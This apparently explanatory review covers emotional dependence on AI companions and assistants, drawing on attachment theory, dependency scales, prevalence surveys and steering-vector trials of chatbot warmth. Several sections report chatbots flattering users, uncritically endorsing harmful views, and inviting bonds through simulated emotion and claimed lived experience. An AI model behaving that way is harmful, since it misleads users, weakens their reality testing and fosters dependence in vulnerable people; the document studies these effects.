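# Emotional dependence on AI companions and assistants: attachment, loss of contact with reality, and what to do when conversations turn concerning

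## What does it mean to be emotionally dependent on a chatbot?

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort, or to manage their feelings, so much that losing it causes distress or it crowds out other support. According to the systematic review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of Companion Artificial Intelligences*, the evidence so far does not establish this pattern of behaviour as a clinical disorder. Psychologists, psychiatrists and computer scientists study it under several names, including reliance, attachment and addiction, and some of their disagreement results from using different terms.

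Today's chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. The model builds a reply from a series of these predictions, each based on the conversation so far. It produces sympathetic wording the same way it produces a recipe. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, call such wording simulated empathy and trace it to probabilistic patterns in language. The model retains nothing between conversations, but many apps save notes or past messages and send them to it with the user's new message, so a chatbot can ask on Thursday how Tuesday's job interview went. Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, argue that this kind of recall builds trust by making the exchange feel familiar.

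An AI companion is a chatbot that a company builds or markets for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika or Character.AI. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, serves many tasks, though people may also turn to it for emotional support. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), companions differ from assistants in that they reply with empathy rather than neutrally, have no particular task to finish, and exist to sustain a long-term bond. The distinction is less clear in practice. An assistant can take on a familiar identity through repeated exchanges, a steady persona and the appearance of memory, according to the editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026).

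People confided in programs long before language models existed. The first well-known case is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in January 1966. ELIZA turned a user's statements back into questions, in a crude parody of a therapist who mostly reflects what the client has said. SmarterArticles' *Real Grief for Simulated Friends* (2026) recounts that colleagues who knew exactly how the program worked began confiding in it, and that Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. As Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, ELIZA's scripted patterns made its limits easy to spot. A language model, by contrast, can keep up a long, open conversation that adapts to the user's history.

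### The four marks of attachment

In psychology, attachment is a lasting bond with a particular figure whom a person seeks out under stress and misses when separated. The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adult relationships, pets, celebrities and objects. Psychologists look for four signs: the person tries to stay close to the figure (proximity maintenance), turns to it for comfort when distressed (safe haven), draws from it the security to explore and act independently (secure base), and suffers when contact ends (separation distress). Liking someone or spending hours with them is not enough. De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, examines each sign and finds all four among users of AI companions, though the evidence for them is uneven.

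Closeness is the easiest part of emotional dependence to show. In interviews, 14 Replika users described daily sessions that lasted from minutes to hours, and some kept the app open while they worked. Habit could explain that use, so users' ratings of closeness are better evidence. In another study that De Freitas cites, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than every human relationship except one with a family member. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships.

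As evidence that AI companions can serve as a safe haven, De Freitas cites experiments in which talking to one temporarily eased loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support. The experiments show that a chatbot can comfort people whom a researcher has asked to use it, but not whether people seek out that particular chatbot when they are ill or frightened.

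Separation distress means sadness or anxiety when contact with the chatbot ends. Replika users who imagined losing their companion expected to mourn it more than any other technology they used. The only loss they expected to mourn more was that of a beloved pet. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed than they would be at losing the other things, which suggests they were imagining something closer to grief than to annoyance at a broken product. However, they were only predicting how they would feel.

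The evidence for a secure base includes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without the app. De Freitas concedes that the secure base claim is the most tentative of the four, because researchers have rarely compared such effects with those of other kinds of support.

*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads* (Khan and Blagrove, 2026) applies a stricter reading of attachment theory, based on the criteria of Mary Ainsworth, the psychologist who developed the theory with Bowlby. Ainsworth called a tie an affectional bond if it lasts, centres on one irreplaceable figure, matters emotionally, makes a person want contact and hurts when broken. The bond is an attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the figure and uses it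 as a base from which to explore. Khan and Blagrove look for evidence of this in behaviour, by testing whether a person under strain chooses this partner over another who is available. Strain includes tiredness and pain, so a distressed user alone at three in the morning would count as under strain. Hours of use and warm questionnaire answers are not enough to show attachment. By this standard, research on companions has documented strong affectional bonds with some features of attachment, but has not established full attachment.

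### Use, reliance, attachment, dependence, addiction

Attachment is also only one of several things people can mean by "hooked." The table separates five of them and gives an invented example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Using a chatbot for some purpose, with no special pull towards it | A student gets help with a cover letter and closes the app |
| Emotional reliance | Turning to a chatbot for support or to manage feelings | A nurse talks through bad shifts with a chatbot most evenings, and phones a friend when it is offline |
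| Attachment | A lasting bond with one particular chatbot | A widower confides in a companion he has named and would not want an equally capable replacement; he still sees his friends |
| Emotional dependence | Reliance so strong that losing the chatbot causes distress, or that other support falls away | A woman no longer rings her sister when upset, and panics during an outage |
| Behavioural addiction | Loss of control over an activity that continues despite serious harm | A teenager keeps deleting the app and reinstalling it, and is failing at school after nights of chatting |

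One of these cases need not lead to another. The widower may never become dependent, and Lakhan describes a similar case in which a person grieves over a major change to a companion while sleep, work and friendships continue as before. Time spent with a chatbot doesn't distinguish the cases either. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotion.

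The line between reliance and dependence is the hardest to draw. When people use AI to make decisions, researchers have a fairly clear test for overreliance, which is whether the user accepted a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues observe that emotional support has no equivalent test, since nobody can say how much comfort is too much. They instead call reliance excessive when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy, and they record harm separately. They studied 114 conversations, excluding pure role-play, donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Of these conversations, 63.2% contained at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, and 10.5% contained visible signs of harm. The donors were volunteers, so the percentages can't be generalised to all users. Some harms are also hard or impossible to detect from a transcript, such as social displacement,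 in which time with a chatbot replaces time with other people.

### Measuring dependence

Most studies measure dependence by questionnaire. For one questionnaire, the LLM-D12, Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote 26 candidate statements and kept 12 after analysing the answers of 526 people in the United Kingdom. Respondents think of the language model they use most and rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral midpoint. The statements fall into two groups of six. Instrumental dependency is reliance on the model for decisions and mental work ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"). Relationship dependency is reliance on the model for company ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion").

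The scale's two halves, instrumental dependency and relationship dependency, have held up in translation. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) found the same two halves among 387 regular users in Turkey after dropping the statement that respondents use the model solely as a tool. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026), people who used a model several times a day scored higher on instrumental dependency than people who used one less than daily, but the two groups did not differ on relationship dependency. Across the whole sample, however, more frequent use was associated with higher scores on both.

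The relationship half is best read as a measure of how companion-like the model has become for someone. Its six statements cover sharing private details, feeling less alone and treating the model as a companion. None mentions distress at losing the model or a failed attempt to cut down, and only one, about a reduced need to talk to others, relates to the chatbot replacing other support. Another reads "It adds to my social life", so a person whose friendships improve thanks to a chatbot scores as more dependent. Yankouskaya and colleagues say that dependency in their sense need not indicate dysfunction.

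Other scales divide dependence differently, including two that Lakhan describes. The 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants, separates emotional closeness, social substitution (AI in place of human contact) and normative regard (respect or moral concern for the AI). Loneliness was associated with social substitution but not with overall attachment, which is a good reason to keep the parts separate. The Generative AI Dependency Scale, which Goh and colleagues developed with 1,333 participants, covers preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal, and a person can score high on it without a bond to any persona. Older tools borrow more directly from addiction research. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, for example, adapts 11 items from the criteria for internet gaming disorder. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based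 chatbots* warns that such symptom lists may confuse emotional and functional dependence. Someone who feels lost without a chatbot may miss its company or may just need it to finish their work.

### The dispute over the words

A 2026 critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, challenged the use of both "attachment" and "addiction" to describe people's relationships with chatbots. It compared what 12 studies of robots and chatbots (ten peer-reviewed, two preprints) had measured with the strict psychological definitions of those terms. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026), the review found that people do form meaningful connections, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In one of the studies, a survey of student Replika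 users, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These results are evidence of companionship, but they don't show whether the students used Replika as a secure base, as in attachment, or had lost control of the habit, as in addiction.

The review's 12 studies are not an exhaustive set. The records of the original database search were lost, so the team checked the included studies again in a second phase. "Not shown" describes the state of the research, and some users could still be attached in the full sense.

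De Freitas takes nearly the opposite position and calls companions "hyper attachment" objects. He argues that they respond, appear to empathise, validate, do not judge and are always there, a combination that pets, celebrities and other people offer only in part. They also draw on the urge to give care. Relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot invites a bond through simulated emotion or self-disclosure, for example, can make the user feel responsible for a companion that seems to need them. De Freitas and the reviewers disagree largely because they use different standards. De Freitas counts a mark of attachment as present when users' habits and feelings resemble it, while Impram, Szabo and their colleagues want evidence for the strictly defined construct. The reviewers' case against the word "attachment" is stronger, given how little is known about the secure base. De Freitas's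 comparisons still show that these bonds are unusually strong for software.

The debate over addiction began earlier, when *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". By contrast, *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intense chatbot use within a behavioural addiction framework, but it is a viewpoint article and does not test the idea. The fullest first-hand material comes from *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study for CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. The researchers searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments about addictive chatbot use and analysed 334 in which people described having the problem themselves.

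They used psychologist Mark Griffiths's six components of addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), interferes with the rest of life (conflict), alters mood, causes bad feelings when it stops (withdrawal), returns after attempts to cut down (relapse), and takes larger and larger amounts to satisfy (tolerance). Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Salience appeared in 109 of these, conflict in 63, relapse in 45, withdrawal in 38 and mood change in 28. The study's list of symptoms does not include tolerance.

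The entries also suggest that "chatbot addiction" takes several forms. The largest group, 125 entries, concerned escapist role-play, in which users lose themselves in stories and invented characters. Another 86 described an emotional bond with a chatbot as friend, partner or confidant, and 13 concerned an "epistemic rabbit hole", a pull towards endless questions. So even among people who feared they were addicted, a minority described emotional dependence on a companion.

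Shen and colleagues present their findings as an answer to critics who see too little evidence of real consequences. They partly succeed, since dozens of people described neglected schoolwork, abandoned hobbies or repeated failures to quit. But the researchers searched for posts about addiction, no clinician examined anyone, and conflict, the component closest to impairment, came up in fewer than one in five of the 334 entries. For comparison, the World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires impaired control, growing priority given to gaming over other activities, and continuation despite harm, typically over 12 months, all of which a forum post can hardly establish. For now, "addiction" plausibly describes some people's experience, but the evidence better supports "emotional dependence", which is a weaker claim.

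### Agreement and reality testing

Some of the Reddit users blamed the chatbot's agreeableness. One, who struggled with low self-esteem, described getting hooked on round-the-clock validation and endless compliments. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The Khazanah Research Institute uses the term "algorithmic conformity" for much the same behavior, in which a companion uncritically endorses a user's views even when they are harmful or unethical.

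People depend on disagreement to notice their mistakes, so a chatbot that constantly agrees can comfort them while making their mistakes harder to notice. Reality testing is the ability to check one's beliefs against evidence and other people's views. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen alongside chatbot use.

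However, dependence and delusion can each occur without the other. Lakhan cautions against equating affection for a chatbot, or talking about it as a person, with psychosis, since people can be attached to a system they know to be artificial. One of the Reddit users wrote that the hardest part was knowing that none of it was real and being too used to it to stop. Someone else may feel no affection for a chatbot and still lose touch with reality if it agrees with every step of a mistaken theory.

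## How many people rely on chatbots emotionally, and which chatbots?

Roughly a third of British adults turn to AI for company or emotional support at least once a year, and about one in twelve do so weekly. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that 0.15% of its users show signs of heightened emotional attachment in a given week. These figures don't measure how many people are emotionally dependent. The one-third figure, from a survey, includes anyone who tried it once, and OpenAI's covers only what software can detect in typed messages.

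### What surveys count

The most useful figures for adults come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Before a four-week trial that assigned them to talk to warmer or colder versions of a chatbot, 2,028 UK adults reported how they already used AI. In the past year, 33% had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample matched the UK census, but everyone in it had agreed to talk to an AI every weekday of the trial. People who dislike chatbots may have declined, so the true figures could be somewhat lower.

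A similar share of American adults who use the internet, 27%, have social interactions with models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), a research group at Elon University. This broad category includes uses listed in the center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) that range from amusement to advice on relationships and company when lonely.

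The widest survey of young people, which Gallup ran online with the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab, covered about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Respondents seem to have meant quite different things by a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles who had one.

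Talking to AI about feelings is about as common among American children. Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children. Only 5% of AI users did so daily and another 8% weekly. When asked whom they would go to first with such a problem, 56% of all the children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

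These answers may understate the habit, because the polling firm reached the children through their parents (SSRS, *The Common Sense Media Census*, 2026), and children may hesitate to report something their parents don't know about. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a national survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that 63.3% of the adolescents who did so had told nobody.

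Small changes in wording change survey results a lot. In 2025, 72% of American teenagers told Common Sense Media that they had used an AI companion at least once. Its report, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), counted ChatGPT or Claude when teenagers used them as companions. Only 33% of the same teenagers used companions for social interaction and relationships, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, CSBA's summary for Californian school boards. That autumn, 16% of American teenagers told Pew Research Center, for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), that they had used chatbots for casual conversation. Teenagers' behaviour is unlikely to have differed this much between the surveys. Someone who spent ten minutes with a novelty character may answer yes to "Have you used an AI companion?", while "casual conversation" leaves out someone who only ever asks for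 advice.

The highest figures need the most careful reading. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That figure would presumably include students like a 17-year-old NPR interviewed, who has a chatbot put her tasks in order when she is overwhelmed by them. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the charity, so they don't represent the country. NPR also reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, but that figure comes from a newer Common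 Sense Media survey and covers any use, including homework.

### What company data count

A company can examine what people typed instead of relying on their memory or candour, as surveys do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in any one week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI looked for patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, which are much closer to emotional dependence than anything in the surveys.

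ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechCrunch's *Three in ten U.S. teens use AI chatbots every day*. The headcount is then simple to work out:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The result of this multiplication is uncertain because it depends on how software sorts the conversations. This software, called a classifier, typically gives each conversation a score, and its makers choose the score above which a conversation counts. Lowering that threshold catches more of the people who are attached but also wrongly flags more of those who aren't. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

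Suppose exactly one million of the 800 million users are emotionally attached by OpenAI's definition. The error rates in the table are invented because OpenAI's post doesn't report any for its own system.

| Threshold | Attached users caught | Other users wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% (500,000) | 0.01% (about 80,000) | about 580,000 | 0.07% |
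| Middle | 80% (800,000) | 0.05% (about 400,000) | about 1.2 million | 0.15% |
| Loose | 95% (950,000) | 0.2% (about 1.6 million) | about 2.55 million | 0.32% |

The share of users flagged more than quadruples from the strict threshold to the loose one, even though the number of attached people stays the same. The middle threshold flags 0.15% of users, which happens to match OpenAI's figure, but a third of those users are false alarms.

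The same arithmetic can be reversed to estimate how many users are attached. If *q* is the share of users flagged, *s* the share of attached users caught and *f* the share of other users wrongly flagged, the true share of attached users is (*q* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*). If *q* is 0.15%, a classifier that catches half of the attached users and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest implies about 2.2 million attached people. One that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1% implies about 500,000. If *f* is also 0.15%, the estimate is zero, because a classifier that correctly clears 99.85% of unattached users would still flag 1.2 million of them, enough to account for every flag. OpenAI may have corrected for such errors before publishing. It calls the figures its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve.

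Whatever the threshold, a classifier can miss social displacement, which often leaves no trace in a transcript. The estimate also covers only ChatGPT, not Replika or Character.AI, where strong bonds are probably more common.

### Why "a third" and "a fraction of one percent" can both be right

By Kirk and colleagues' figures, about 330 in every 1,000 British adults used AI for company or support during the past year, 80 of them weekly and 40 daily. If OpenAI's rate held for all 1,000, one or two would show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. These figures are compatible because most people who have sought comfort from a chatbot don't do it often, and most who do aren't necessarily neglecting anyone or anything.

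The time periods differ too. OpenAI's 0.15% covers one week, and its post does not report how many of the same people are counted again the next week. Over 52 weeks, the share of a fixed group of users could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people were counted every week, to 7.8%, if they were entirely new each week. The denominators also differ, since OpenAI's includes everyone who used ChatGPT that week, even if only to fix a spreadsheet.

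Among Americans who use AI socially, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, and 36% said they would not miss it at all, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. Eleven percent would rather talk to their AI companion than to friends or family. Social users make up 27% of American adults online, so the 24% and 11% correspond to about 6% and 3% of that population. The questions address the two parts of emotional dependence, distress at loss and the crowding out of other support, but they measure only what users predict and prefer.

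The larger "dependency" figures for children cover more than emotional dependence. Common Sense Media found that 29% of young AI users gave at least one answer suggesting dependency, and that 20% would find a month without AI hard. One of its three dependency questions is about homework and another is about AI in general. On the only emotional question, 11% agreed that AI sometimes seems to understand them better than most people do. Together, the surveys make it plausible that a few percent of people rely heavily on chatbots for emotional support, but it is still unknown how many of them are dependent.

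### Assistants far outnumber companions

Most of this emotional use happens on chatbots that weren't designed for it. Kirk and colleagues found that 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI designed for companionship. These are presumably percentages of the 33% who had sought company or support from AI, since 68% of the whole sample would be more people than had done so. If so, about 22% of UK adults had used an assistant this way in the past year and fewer than 2% had used a dedicated companion.

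A Common Sense Media survey of American children suggests the same, though less directly. When asked which AI they used most for any purpose, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's products. No companion app appears among the published answers, but the survey didn't include one in its examples of chatbots.

Many more people have tried a companion than these numbers suggest. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, and two in five had used one for emotional advice or therapeutic support. One in five Americans have interacted with AI made to simulate a romantic partner, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). Curiosity explains some of this, and loose definitions of "companion" probably raise the figures too.

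The typical companion user may still be more attached than the typical assistant user. De Freitas's comparisons showed that Replika users feel closer to their chatbot than ChatGPT users do to theirs. But according to Kirk and colleagues' figures, assistants have nearly 14 times as many emotional users as companions, so dependence would have to be nearly 14 times as common among companions' emotional users for the two groups to contain equal numbers of dependent people. Measures aimed only at companion apps could therefore miss a large share of those affected.

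### Who is over-represented?

The evidence is strongest for young adults and older teenagers. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, the odds of having used AI for company or support fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 60-year-old had a little under half the odds of a 20-year-old. Among minors, such use rises with age. Common Sense Media found that 29% of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 48% of those aged 16 and 17. McBain and colleagues found that the odds of having asked AI for mental health advice were 3.65 times as high for 18- to 21-year-olds as for 12- to 14-year-olds, and about twice as high for women and girls as for men and boys.

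Heavy users of AI in the UK sample were 11 times as likely as others to have sought company or support from it. In a joint study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest ChatGPT users' conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included pet names, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Part of this link is almost automatic, because someone who talks to a chatbot all day has more chances to have every kind of conversation with it. The link therefore doesn't show that heavy use leads people into emotional use.

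The evidence that isolated people rely more on chatbots emotionally is weaker than public debate suggests, though lonely children do turn to AI more. Among young AI users, 45% of those who often or sometimes feel lonely had discussed feelings or problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. A chatbot was the first choice of confidant for 14% of children who are often lonely and 3% of those who rarely or never are. Gallup also found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, and more AI companionship among those with online-only friends.

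Researchers on a Rithm Project study told KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, that the number of friends a young person has, and even feelings of loneliness, barely predict dependent use. They found that feeling like a burden, being unable to be oneself and having no one to turn to predict it much better. A teenager with plenty of friends can still believe that none of them wants to hear about a panic attack. These results are compatible with Common Sense Media's, which counted any conversation about feelings, while the Rithm Project looked at dependence.

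These users are not necessarily cut off from professional help. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months had nearly twice the odds of also asking a chatbot. It is less clear how many struggling young people turn to chatbots. In the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), only 12% of young people who reported mental health struggles used generative AI for support, a lower share than McBain and colleagues found among young people in general. All of these surveys capture a single point in time, and Gallup's and Common Sense Media's researchers both caution that they cannot tell from their data whether lonely people seek out AI or AI makes people lonelier.

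## How does the bond form, and why can it grow as enjoyment fades?

People seem to bond with a chatbot when it acts warmly and when they talk to it about personal matters. The bond can strengthen over weeks even as the conversations become less enjoyable. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare the groups. Users' grief after an update shows that a bond existed, but not what created it.

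Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can come to want something more while liking it less. A smoker, for example, may crave the twentieth cigarette of the day and barely enjoy it. Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran two trials to test whether a milder form of this happens with chatbots.

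### A dial for warmth

To test the effect of warmth, the researchers needed versions of one chatbot that differed in little else. They used a steering vector to change the behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which revises them. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer. The right numbers shift every reply toward a trait such as warmth, without any written instruction.

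Kirk and colleagues trained the vector on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one warm and one cold. The warm replies showed relationship-seeking behaviour, including humour and claims of lived experience, and the cold replies avoided it. Training adjusted the vector's numbers until adding the vector made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely.

Multiplying the vector by a number sets its strength. The trials used five strengths: −1 (the coldest), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), +0.5 and +1 (the warmest). Telling the model to be friendly would have been easier, but users can talk a model out of an instruction. In a simulation, requests to change style moved instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, but moved models steered with the vector by less than a quarter of a point.

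Increasing the model's warmth also made it more sycophantic. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a strength of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, though the trials used a slightly narrower range of strengths. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

In the main trial, the 2,028 British adults from Kirk and colleagues' survey agreed to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person a topic, either their emotional and personal life or British policy debates, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had one session and, about a month later, answered a survey.

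Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot within each trial, so the differences between warm and cold versions are causal evidence. They were not randomly assigned to trials, so differences between one session and a month of sessions could partly reflect differences between the participants.

### Less engaging, more missed

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the chatbot was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm versions (+0.5 and +1) scored 11 points higher than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of that change came from falling ratings for the warm versions, and the other half from rising ratings for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between warm and cold versions and stayed steady all month.

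Every Friday, participants also rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", the trial's measure of separation distress. Ratings averaged about 6 points higher for the warm versions. Across all versions, they rose by about 1.9 points a week, and they rose faster for the warmer ones. The increase came mainly from the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Separation distress ought to appear then, but the timing makes the increase look more like a reaction to the approaching end than a steady build-up.

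The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't rely on self-report. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported far more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9 on the 100-point scale). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. However, people also said goodbye fairly often to the coldest version, some of them probably out of politeness, and the overall difference between warm and cold versions was not statistically significant.

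Attachment peaked when the chatbot's warmth was set to a moderate strength of +0.5. It was lower at +1, where the chatbot's emotional displays and claims of lived experience may have put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become steadily more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a strength of about +0.28, not far from the peak.

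Ordinary training could help explain this trend, because companies often train models on people's judgements of brief, isolated exchanges, where warmth is most appealing. In this trial, a company relying on first-session ratings would have overestimated the advantage of the warm versions nearly threefold.

Reliance also depended on the topic of conversation. People who discussed their feelings scored 8.6 points higher than people who debated policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points to 10 over the month. The chatbot's warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The reliance questions somewhat favoured emotional talk, because they covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, which come up less in a policy debate. Still, the results suggest that making a chatbot colder would not remove the appeal of confiding in it.

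### One extra case for every 23 people

Averages can hide opposite responses, so the researchers estimated how each participant's liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and wanting (how sad they were when the week's conversations ended) changed over time. They then grouped people by whether each measure rose or fell.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
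| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Nearly half of participants liked the chatbot more and missed it more, as people do with most things they enjoy. But 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, a worrying profile that Kirk and colleagues regard as a signal that dependency is forming.

To show how much warmth added to the risk, they used a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

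number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among exposed people − risk among unexposed people)

If a side effect occurs in 25% of people who take a drug and 20% of people who don't, the difference is 5 percentage points and the number needed to harm is 20. A smaller number means a more harmful exposure.

For warm versions compared with cold ones, the number was 23. This implies a difference of about 4.3 percentage points, and the reported odds ratio suggests a rise from roughly 21% to 25%. For warm versions with emotional conversations compared with cold versions with political ones, the number was 11, or a rise from roughly 18% to 27%. Of these conditions, an emotional conversation with a warm chatbot is the closest to how people use companions.

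These figures include anyone whose enjoyment trended down and whose sadness trended up, however slightly, so they don't mean that a quarter of users become emotionally dependent. Nearly a fifth of the people who discussed policy with a cold chatbot also fitted the profile. The difference between the groups is more informative than the 23.0% because it shows what warmth and emotional talk added.

### Wellbeing, memory and beliefs about AI

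People increasingly wanted to keep using the warm versions, but warmth had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues scored both from measures of depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing taken before and after the month. For emotional health, the estimated difference between the warm and cold versions was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical gap between one person's score and the average). This rules out all but a very small average effect over a month, whether good or bad. The warm versions did lift people's mood straight after a conversation, but the lift shrank as the weeks passed.

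Emotional conversations left people with slightly worse emotional health than political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the group that had only one session, people who debated policy for a month ended up slightly better off, and people who discussed their feelings ended up about the same. Emotional conversations may therefore have done no harm, and only taken time that people could have spent on something slightly more beneficial. This is only a plausible reading, because people were not randomly assigned to the trials.

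Memory had surprisingly little effect, given Yankouskaya and colleagues' argument that recall builds trust. Participants clearly noticed it, but it made no difference to their wellbeing or to how engaging they found the chatbot, and it made the chatbot seem only slightly more like a friend. By contrast, when Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults about their romantic relationships with AI for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, several said that memory had brought them closer. One woman felt that her companion genuinely cared because it brought up small details she had mentioned days before.

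The two findings may be compatible. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people rated warm chatbots as remembering more even when the chatbots had no memory, so warmth can create some of the same impression as memory. Many of the interviewees had also been in their relationships for much longer than a month, so their chatbots had far more to remember.

The warm versions also changed what people believed about AI. Participants still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but warmth moved their ratings about 14 points towards "friend" on a 100-point scale. It raised ratings of how conscious AI seems by 11 points, and belief that AI really is conscious by about 5, although most people still doubted it. In the single-session trial, warmth had no detectable effect a month later on belief that AI really is conscious.

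### Does this also describe a marriage?

In many good relationships, people also come to enjoy something less but would miss it more, and few would call that harmful dependence. A couple's excitement wears off after the first months, but they would be more upset to part after ten years than after ten weeks.

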